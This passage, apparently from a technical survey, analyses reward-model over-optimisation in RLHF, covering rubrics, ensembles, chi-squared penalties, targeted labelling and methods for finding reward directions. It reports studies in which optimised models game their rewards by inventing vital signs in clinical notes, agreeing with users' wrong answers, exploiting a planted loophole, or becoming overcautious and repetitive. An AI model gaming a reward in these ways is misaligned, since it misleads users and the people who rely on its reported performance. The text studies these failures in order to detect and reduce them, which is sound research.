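Their formula makes it easy to compare two bad reward models, one that reverses the order of the best 10% of responses and one that reverses the order of the worst 90%. At KL = 2.4, both give an average true reward of 0.925, compared with 0.967 for a perfect reward model. At KL = 3.6, the model that reverses the best 10% gives 0.91, and the one that reverses the worst 90% gives 0.99. As KL increases further, these values approach 0.90 and 1.

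The theorem applies when the link is wrong, because each proxy score still corresponds to a single true reward. It does not apply when the direction is wrong or features are omitted, since responses with the same proxy score can then have different true rewards.

High-reward responses are rare under the model being trained, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. Training an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on 5,000 such responses did not help in their tests, so they used rubrics instead, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric, compared two strong responses, and added criteria that distinguished them. Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubric scores and used GPT-4.1 to judge how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B.

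On medical prompts, the initial rubrics gave a win rate of 21.7%. Refining them raised it to 22.4% with one pair of good responses, 26.5% with one pair of excellent responses, and 34.4% with four diverse pairs of excellent responses. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training.

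Refinement also improved the rubrics' agreement with the judge, from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of stronger responses and from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weaker ones, counting ties as errors. This supports the theory but does not isolate the cause. Rubrics refined with four excellent pairs, without the added diversity, agreed with the judge more often on the stronger responses (49.2%) but gave a lower win rate on medical prompts (31.4%). In addition, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, although scores also improved on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts.

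Better data at the top of the scale can correct a wrong link, and new criteria can also add a missing feature. For one patient with serious symptoms, the initial rubric left out urgent imaging, and the refined rubric required the answer to mention it.

### Averaging several reward models

Another common remedy is to optimise the average of several reward models. To analyse it, Monteiro Paes and colleagues first derive the loss in true reward from optimising a proxy r̂. The gain in true reward is the covariance, under the reference policy, between a response's true reward and its weight, which is exp(r̂(x)/β) divided by its average. An error of e(x) in the proxy multiplies the weight by exp(e(x)/β), apart from normalisation. The weights therefore grow exponentially with the error and with 1/β, but the loss need not, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that it does. When a linear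 reward has the wrong direction, the loss is (1 − ρ)/β, which only doubles when β halves.

They then prove that, as the number of reward models n grows, the policy's true reward converges at a rate of 1/√n to that of a policy optimised against the models' shared mean. Averaging therefore corrects the error if that mean equals the true reward, but it doesn't remove a mistake that every model makes. This matches earlier experiments, which found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant in their bound can reach 5 billion. They ran no experiments on ensembles.

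Averaging several reward models corrects some of the errors in the Gaussian examples but not others. If ten linear reward models have independent errors and each has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, their average has a cosine of 0.97, which raises the gain at KL = 4.5 from 2.4 to 2.9. For the omitted feature, the average of ten independent weights of typical size 0.5 has a typical size of about 0.16, which moves the peak from KL = 10 to about 820. Averaging does not improve the straight-line fit, because every model learns a slope of about 6. It also doesn't help with an omitted feature if all the models learned the same misleading weight from the same data.

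### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that over-optimisation is partly due to a weakness in the KL penalty. Their argument uses the coverage factor from the previous section, which converts training error into a bound on the policy's reward error. For data from the reference policy, the square of this factor is C_π, the average of π(x)/π_ref(x) over responses x drawn from the policy π. The KL divergence averages only the logarithm of this ratio, so it can be modest even when C_π is huge. For example, shifting the mean of a standard normal distribution by 3 gives a KL divergence of 4.5 and a C_π of about 8,100.

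The chi-squared divergence equals (C_π − 1)/2, so penalising it directly limits the coverage factor. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

χPO keeps both the KL and χ² penalties. The KL term prevents the best policy from giving any response a probability of zero, so χPO can train directly on comparisons, as DPO does. It replaces DPO's log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips large differences.

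Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, χPO's true reward falls short of any chosen policy π* by at most about

V e^(2R) √(C_π* log(|Π|/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The bound requires good coverage only of π*, not of every policy that training might produce. It has several conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R.
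- The class contains the best policy under the combined penalty.
- The reward gaps that its policies imply are at most V.
- The developer has tuned β to C_π*, which is usually unknown.

The factor e^(2R) is also 22,000 when R = 5, so the bound may be useless at realistic sample sizes.

They also construct a problem in which χPO's error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, but DPO's shrinks no faster than 1/log n at any temperature. Two of the responses are so rare that, with constant probability, the data contain neither. DPO may then favour the wrong one if the temperature is low, and its policy stays too close to the reference policy if the temperature is high. Halving an error of order 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

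A KL penalty can be enough if the reward estimates are pessimistic. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* proves that if uncertain rewards are marked down, the data only need to cover the best policy. For a class of penalties that includes chi-squared, its guarantee requires neither pessimism nor coverage. Both guarantees are for the reward minus the penalty, so they compare the learned policy with one that also stays near the reference policy.

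Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts. After one pass over the data at β = 0.05, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO fell to 48.0% and DPO to 38.0%. At β = 0.005, four passes left χPO at 51.6% and DPO at 0.5%. χPO was far more robust, but its best result was hardly better than DPO's. The comparison at equal β also favours χPO, because the same β gives it a stronger penalty.

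In the straight-line example, a chi-squared penalty slows the decline without preventing it. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the policy's density is the reference density multiplied by a straight line, with negative values set to zero. The average true reward peaks at −0.15 near β = 0.016 and does not return to −10 until β is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, whereas under the KL penalty, halving β from 2 to 1 was enough to lose the entire gain. The temperature therefore needs much less careful tuning. The learned link is still wrong, however, and Huang and colleagues' guarantee does not apply because no straight line equals the true reward. For a linear reward with the wrong direction, the policy still achieves only a fraction ρ of the gain it would have with the right direction.

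### Labelling what the policy will produce

Labelling the kinds of outputs that the optimised policy is likely to produce addresses the cause more directly. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study how to choose a few outputs for expert labelling before optimisation begins. They bound the loss in KL-penalised reward by the product of 1/(2β), a coverage factor and the variance of the reward error on the labelled distribution. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy that training might produce to its probability of being labelled.

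They derive the distribution that minimises this factor in the worst case, assuming the true reward lies within a known distance of the current one. Developers can rarely verify that assumption. To sample from the distribution, they draw outputs from a policy optimised against the current reward and keep the less probable ones more often.

One experiment used a model that writes clinical notes and an automated judge that rewards completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, which were rare before optimisation. A stronger language model, standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and the researchers used the labels to revise the judge's rubric. When the eight notes came from the original model, the share of the model's notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When the eight came from the new distribution, that share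 fell to 1.0%.

In another experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the original model's answers, but 256 labels from the new distribution reduced it to 2.1%.

In the Gaussian examples, labels of this kind would reveal both errors that cause a decline. Only one input in 740 has u above 3 under the reference policy, but almost all inputs do under a policy optimised against the straight-line reward at β = 1. The straight line starts to mislead in this region, and the new labels would show the reward falling there. The reward model also needs a nonlinear link to use these labels, because refitting a straight line can only change its slope.

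## Checking whether a real reward model has this structure

The harm from optimisation depends partly on whether the true reward varies along one direction or several, and there is limited evidence about which is closer to real preferences. In the most direct test so far, one shared direction predicted people's choices as well as a model with a separate direction for each user. That test covered only rewards that are linear in an existing reward model's features. A shared linear reward always has just one direction, so the test could not show whether a shared reward varies along several.

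### Why a linear last layer is weak evidence

Most reward models multiply the last hidden state h by a fixed vector a, so the reward is a·h. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, lists Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as an example. It also lists exceptions such as ArmoRM, which combines several objectives with weights that depend on the prompt. A reward model with a single linear head is always a single-index function of h with a linear link, regardless of what people prefer.

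The architecture guarantees that the reward is one projection of the hidden state h, but the earlier layers can compute almost any function of the input and store it in h. For example, the reward u − w²/2 from the previous section depends on two input directions. If the network computes the hidden state (u, w²), the head (1, −½) gives exactly this reward, which is then one projection of the hidden state but not of the input. A meaningful test therefore needs a representation that preference training has not shaped, such as the embeddings of an ordinary language model.

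A reward can also combine many qualities and still have one direction. If helpfulness is the projection onto b and tone is the projection onto c, then twice the helpfulness plus the tone is the projection onto 2b + c. A second direction is necessary only if the weights vary between prompts or people, or if the qualities combine nonlinearly.

A reward model can output a single score without depending on a single feature direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) attributes reward hacking partly to compressing many human aims into one number. That compression can lose information whether the number depends on one projection of the features or many.

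### Four tests for the number of directions

The gradient of a single-index reward σ*(θ*·x) is σ*′(θ*·x)θ*, which always lies along θ*. We can check for this by computing the fitted reward's gradient at many responses, averaging the outer products ∇r∇rᵀ, and finding the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. A reward that depends on k directions gives at most k nonzero eigenvalues.

The test does not require Gaussian inputs, but it does require accurate gradients, which an accurate reward model may not have. Suppose the true reward is u and the fitted reward is u + 0.1 sin(100w), where u and w are independent standard normal variables. The error adds only 0.5% to the variance of the reward, yet the eigenvalue is 50 for w, which has no effect on the true reward, and 1 for u. If real embeddings lie near a curved surface, the gradients can also point off the surface, where they measure how the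 reward changes toward inputs that no text produces. The eigenvalues also depend on the scale of each coordinate.

**Sliced inverse regression** rescales the inputs so that their covariance is the identity matrix, sorts them by score, and divides them into slices with similar scores. It then averages the inputs in each slice and finds the principal components of those averages. If the reward is single-index and the inputs satisfy the linearity condition that makes a wrong preference link harmless, the slice averages all lie on one line.

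The method misses the direction when the link is an even function, such as the quartic link from earlier sections, unless it compares the slices' variances instead of their averages. Yes-or-no labels give only two slices, whose averages always lie on a line, so the test finds at most one direction, however many the reward depends on.

Non-Gaussian inputs can create a false second direction. Let x₁ be standard normal and x₂ = (x₁² − 1)/√2. The two are uncorrelated and both have variance 1. If the reward is x₁, the slice averages follow a parabola and both eigenvalues equal 1, although the reward depends only on x₁.

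**Principal components of preference pairs.** This method subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's in each pair, then finds the directions in which these differences d vary most. It assumes that preference causes much of the variation. But without centring, the components are computed from the average of ddᵀ, which stays the same if the two responses in a pair are swapped, so they don't depend on which response people chose. Centring subtracts the average difference, but when the features are Gaussian, that average is what reveals the reward direction.

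**Held-out accuracy.** One check is to fit reward models with one direction, then two, and so on, and compare their accuracy on new prompts. This needs no Gaussian assumption, but an extra direction can improve accuracy even when the reward depends on only one. In the parabola example with reward −x₁², a linear reward model does no better than chance using x₁ alone but ranks every pair correctly once it can also use x₂. If accuracy does not improve, the cause may be too little data.

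The studies below use the last two tests. None uses gradient outer products or sliced inverse regression.

### Principal components in two reward models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used 550,000 preference pairs from sources including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They took embeddings from two existing reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, and tested each of the top 100 principal components as a separate reward.

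The first component had the best overall accuracy. On RewardBench it scored 73.5% with Gemma and 86.9% with Llama, compared with 73.3% and 86.2% for a single head trained on the same pairs. Other components did much better on particular qualities. With Gemma, one component scored 96.4% on humour and 79.8% on user-friendliness, compared with 69.0% and 50.6% for the trained head. Choosing the best of 100 components inflates these figures, but not by enough to explain them, because the best of 100 random guessers would score about 65% with 80 test pairs and a free choice of sign.

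This looks like one dominant direction plus several specialised ones, but neither half of that description is secure. Luo, Yang and colleagues justify their method by expanding the Bradley–Terry objective for small reward gaps t:

log Λ(t) = −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8 + …

After centring, the t/2 term averages to zero. The remaining term favours the direction with the smallest variance, but the first component has the largest, so the expansion does not explain the first component's success. A likelier explanation is that both backbones are already reward models, and their training has separated good responses from bad ones along the original head.

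The specialised components come from a test set that judges each category by its own criterion. They show that a joke and a scientific explanation call for different rewards, but not that overall preference within one population needs several directions. Luo, Yang and colleagues also combined the 100 components using five labelled examples per category, which raised accuracy with Gemma from 71.4% to 90.0%. The same procedure with 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from adapting to the category rather than from the principal components.

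### Does each person need a separate direction?

Personalised reward models usually express each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared rewards. *LoRe* (2025) learns the shared rewards and then fits only the weights for a new user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) starts from a low-rank factorisation of a table of users' choices. "Low-rank" here refers to the number of reward functions in the population, so if everyone had the same reward, the rank would be one even if that reward depended on hundreds of input directions.

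*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the individual weights help predict preferences. It used frozen 4,096-dimensional embeddings from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and split each user's direction into a shared part and a personal part. For 200 users of the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 pairs each, the model reached about 67% accuracy on held-out pairs, against 64% for the original reward head. Removing every personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, whether the model had one shared basis direction or twenty.

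The result also held for new users. The shared direction alone scored 66.6%, and adding a personal part lowered this to 65.4% with five pairs per user and 66.1% with fifty. On PRISM, a dataset with 1,029 users but far fewer pairs for each, a user's own direction again predicted no better than another user's.

The method can find personal directions when they are strong enough. On synthetic users with conflicting tastes, personal directions scored 91% and a single global direction scored 52%. When Eldagla and colleagues added opposing preferences to the real PRISM embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Weaker individual differences, or differences that these embeddings do not represent linearly, could still exist.

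Their replication also corrects earlier evidence for personalisation. The code released with *LoRe* formatted rejected responses as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen responses as plain text, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, and private correspondence with *LoRe*'s developers indicated that it had affected the published figures.

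### A stable score without a stable vector

Single-index theory measures success by the cosine between the learned direction and θ*. On real embeddings, this can be misleading. Eldagla and colleagues compared several directions both as vectors and by the scores they give to held-out pairs:

| Directions compared | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fits to two separate halves of Community Alignment users | 0.37 | 0.92 |
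| Community Alignment fit and original head | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| PRISM fit and original head | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| PRISM fit and Community Alignment fit | 0.03 | 0.61 |

The cosine between two directions equals the correlation between their scores when every direction has the same variance, as Higuchi and colleagues assume. Otherwise, the two can differ greatly. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83 because almost all the variation in both scores comes from the first feature.

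For policy optimisation, the correlation of scores can be more useful than the cosine. In the previous section's linear example, an error in direction multiplied the gain by the cosine ρ. If the Gaussian inputs have a general covariance matrix Σ, the policy's centre moves by Σa/β instead of a/β, and the gain is multiplied by the correlation instead. If one half's direction were the true reward, a policy optimised for the other half's direction would achieve 92% of the possible gain, rather than the 37% implied by the cosine. This is less reassuring for real embeddings, where a policy may move far along directions in which the training responses hardly varied.

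The last row of the table suggests that the direction also depends on the population or the prompts. The PRISM direction scored 59.8% on Community Alignment pairs, below the original head's 63.6% and the 70.5% that a direction fitted to Community Alignment reached in the same comparison. A logistic regression on the Community Alignment pairs also gives a single direction but reached only 64.9%, so the fitting procedure, particularly its regularisation, can matter as much as the number of directions.

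### Length and formatting

If the reward direction overlaps with length or formatting, optimisation will increase them along with quality. Eldagla and colleagues estimated directions for eleven concepts from contrasting pairs of responses written by a language model. The original Skywork head had a cosine of 0.49 with helpfulness and 0.36 with formatting, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The direction fitted to Community Alignment had cosines of only 0.06 with helpfulness and 0.05 with formatting.

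Such labels depend on which language model wrote the contrasting text. When a different model wrote it, the two directions for a concept had an average cosine of only 0.67 across six concepts, and the direction for repetition reversed. Length was a poor predictor of people's choices in Community Alignment, where the response with more words won only 50.8% of the time, but a fitted reward could still correlate with length.

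Other reward models clearly favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47 in four tests. Its correction lowered none of these correlations and raised one from 0.37 to 0.44. A correlation alone does not prove bias, because longer answers can be better. The hard part of RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, separates length from quality by making the rejected responses longer and better formatted than the preferred ones.

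*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between length and reward on this set for a standard reward model based on Gemma-2B. The paper's own model, BNRM, reduced the correlation to 0.12. Accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, so BNRM still scored the wrong response higher in nearly two thirds of the pairs.

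### Rewards built from non-negative factors

BNRM represents each response by 1,024 non-negative factors and multiplies them by non-negative weights shared across all responses. Training pushes most factors and weights towards zero. The reward is linear in the factors, so having 1,024 of them does not show that preference has 1,024 directions.

Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to interpret the most heavily weighted factors. They report that seven themes, such as safety refusals and step-by-step guidance, recur across random seeds, a different base model and a different dataset. In their table, only four of the seven appear in all five settings. Some factors also have contradictory labels. In one run, factor 823 is labelled as both refusing unsafe requests and complying with them. The factors may be easier to inspect than ordinary hidden states, but they do not cleanly separate the reasons for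 a preference.

The evidence on over-optimisation is mixed too. With best-of-n sampling, Duan and colleagues found that a standard reward model led to over-optimisation as KL increased, while BNRM stayed aligned with the gold reward. They also used BNRM to train two language models with PPO and reported average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over eight benchmarks. However, the printed averages for the original models are too low, and the individual scores in the same table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. For the first model, one trivia benchmark accounts for 4.9 of the 7.5 points. Two human experts preferred the first trained model to the original in 51% of comparisons and the original in 31%, but this does not show how much of the improvement came from BNRM rather than PPO.

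Keeping several reward dimensions separate may also help to detect over-optimisation. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalises each dimension before combining them and tracks the balance between them. This balance drifts in a reward-hacked run but not in a healthy one, while a Bradley–Terry score keeps rising. The drift can warn of over-optimisation only if the omitted or exploited feature affects one of the dimensions.

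### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for over-optimisation in the reward model's representation. Their model, InfoRM, maps each response to a normal distribution over a latent vector and predicts the reward from a sample. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard normal, which discourages the model from encoding information that does not help predict preferences.

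They recorded the latent vectors of responses generated before reinforcement learning, then measured how far later responses were from the centre of those vectors. They used Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which the original responses varied little. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were, for example, overcautious, off-target or repetitive. Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets, the hacked responses were consistently much further from the centre than the others. In a test with one model, ordinary Euclidean distance did not separate the two groups. This suggests that hacking moves responses in directions that the original data covered poorly.

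The pattern did not appear reliably in a standard reward model, so it may be a product of InfoRM's training. Distance also measures how far responses have moved, whether or not they have got worse. In the Gaussian examples, a policy optimised for exactly the right linear reward at KL = 4.5 moves three standard deviations along θ*. A test on that projection with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 66% of its responses, although the policy had only improved. Miao and colleagues base their alarm on the proportion of responses that such a test flags. They first remove extreme examples from the original responses to make them look more Gaussian, which shrinks the estimated variance and makes later responses seem further from the originals.

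GPT-4 judged that InfoRM improved the trained policies. On helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B, InfoRM's policy won 58.5% of comparisons with a policy trained with a standard reward model and lost 13.9%. The advantage was less consistent when the standard method included a KL penalty. In that comparison, InfoRM won 29.7% and lost 37.8% on harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a penalty on Mahalanobis distance changed the results to 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses. GPT-4 both identified the hacked responses and judged the policies, so the two kinds of evidence are not fully independent.

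### Directions in the policy's parameters

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses low-dimensional structure, but in the policy's weights. Its directions describe how training changes the language model. They are unrelated to the reward's feature direction θ*, and finding them does not help determine how many projections a reward depends on.

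For each weight matrix, they subtracted the initial weights from the current ones and found the dominant direction of the change. In a clean run, these directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8. In a run with reward hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. As a remedy, they first do a few steps of supervised training on clean data, then restrict reinforcement learning to the 1, 5 or 10 main directions of change from those steps.

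They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. With the restricted updates, it was still between 0.51 and 0.53.

The result is striking but preliminary. It comes from one small model with a planted loophole, not from errors in a reward model trained on preferences. The method also requires clean training data, which may not exist for the behaviour that developers want to improve. Part of the benefit could come from slower learning, since the projection discards most of each gradient. A comparison with randomly chosen directions would help to settle this, but the study compared the method only with two others that smooth training without restricting its direction.
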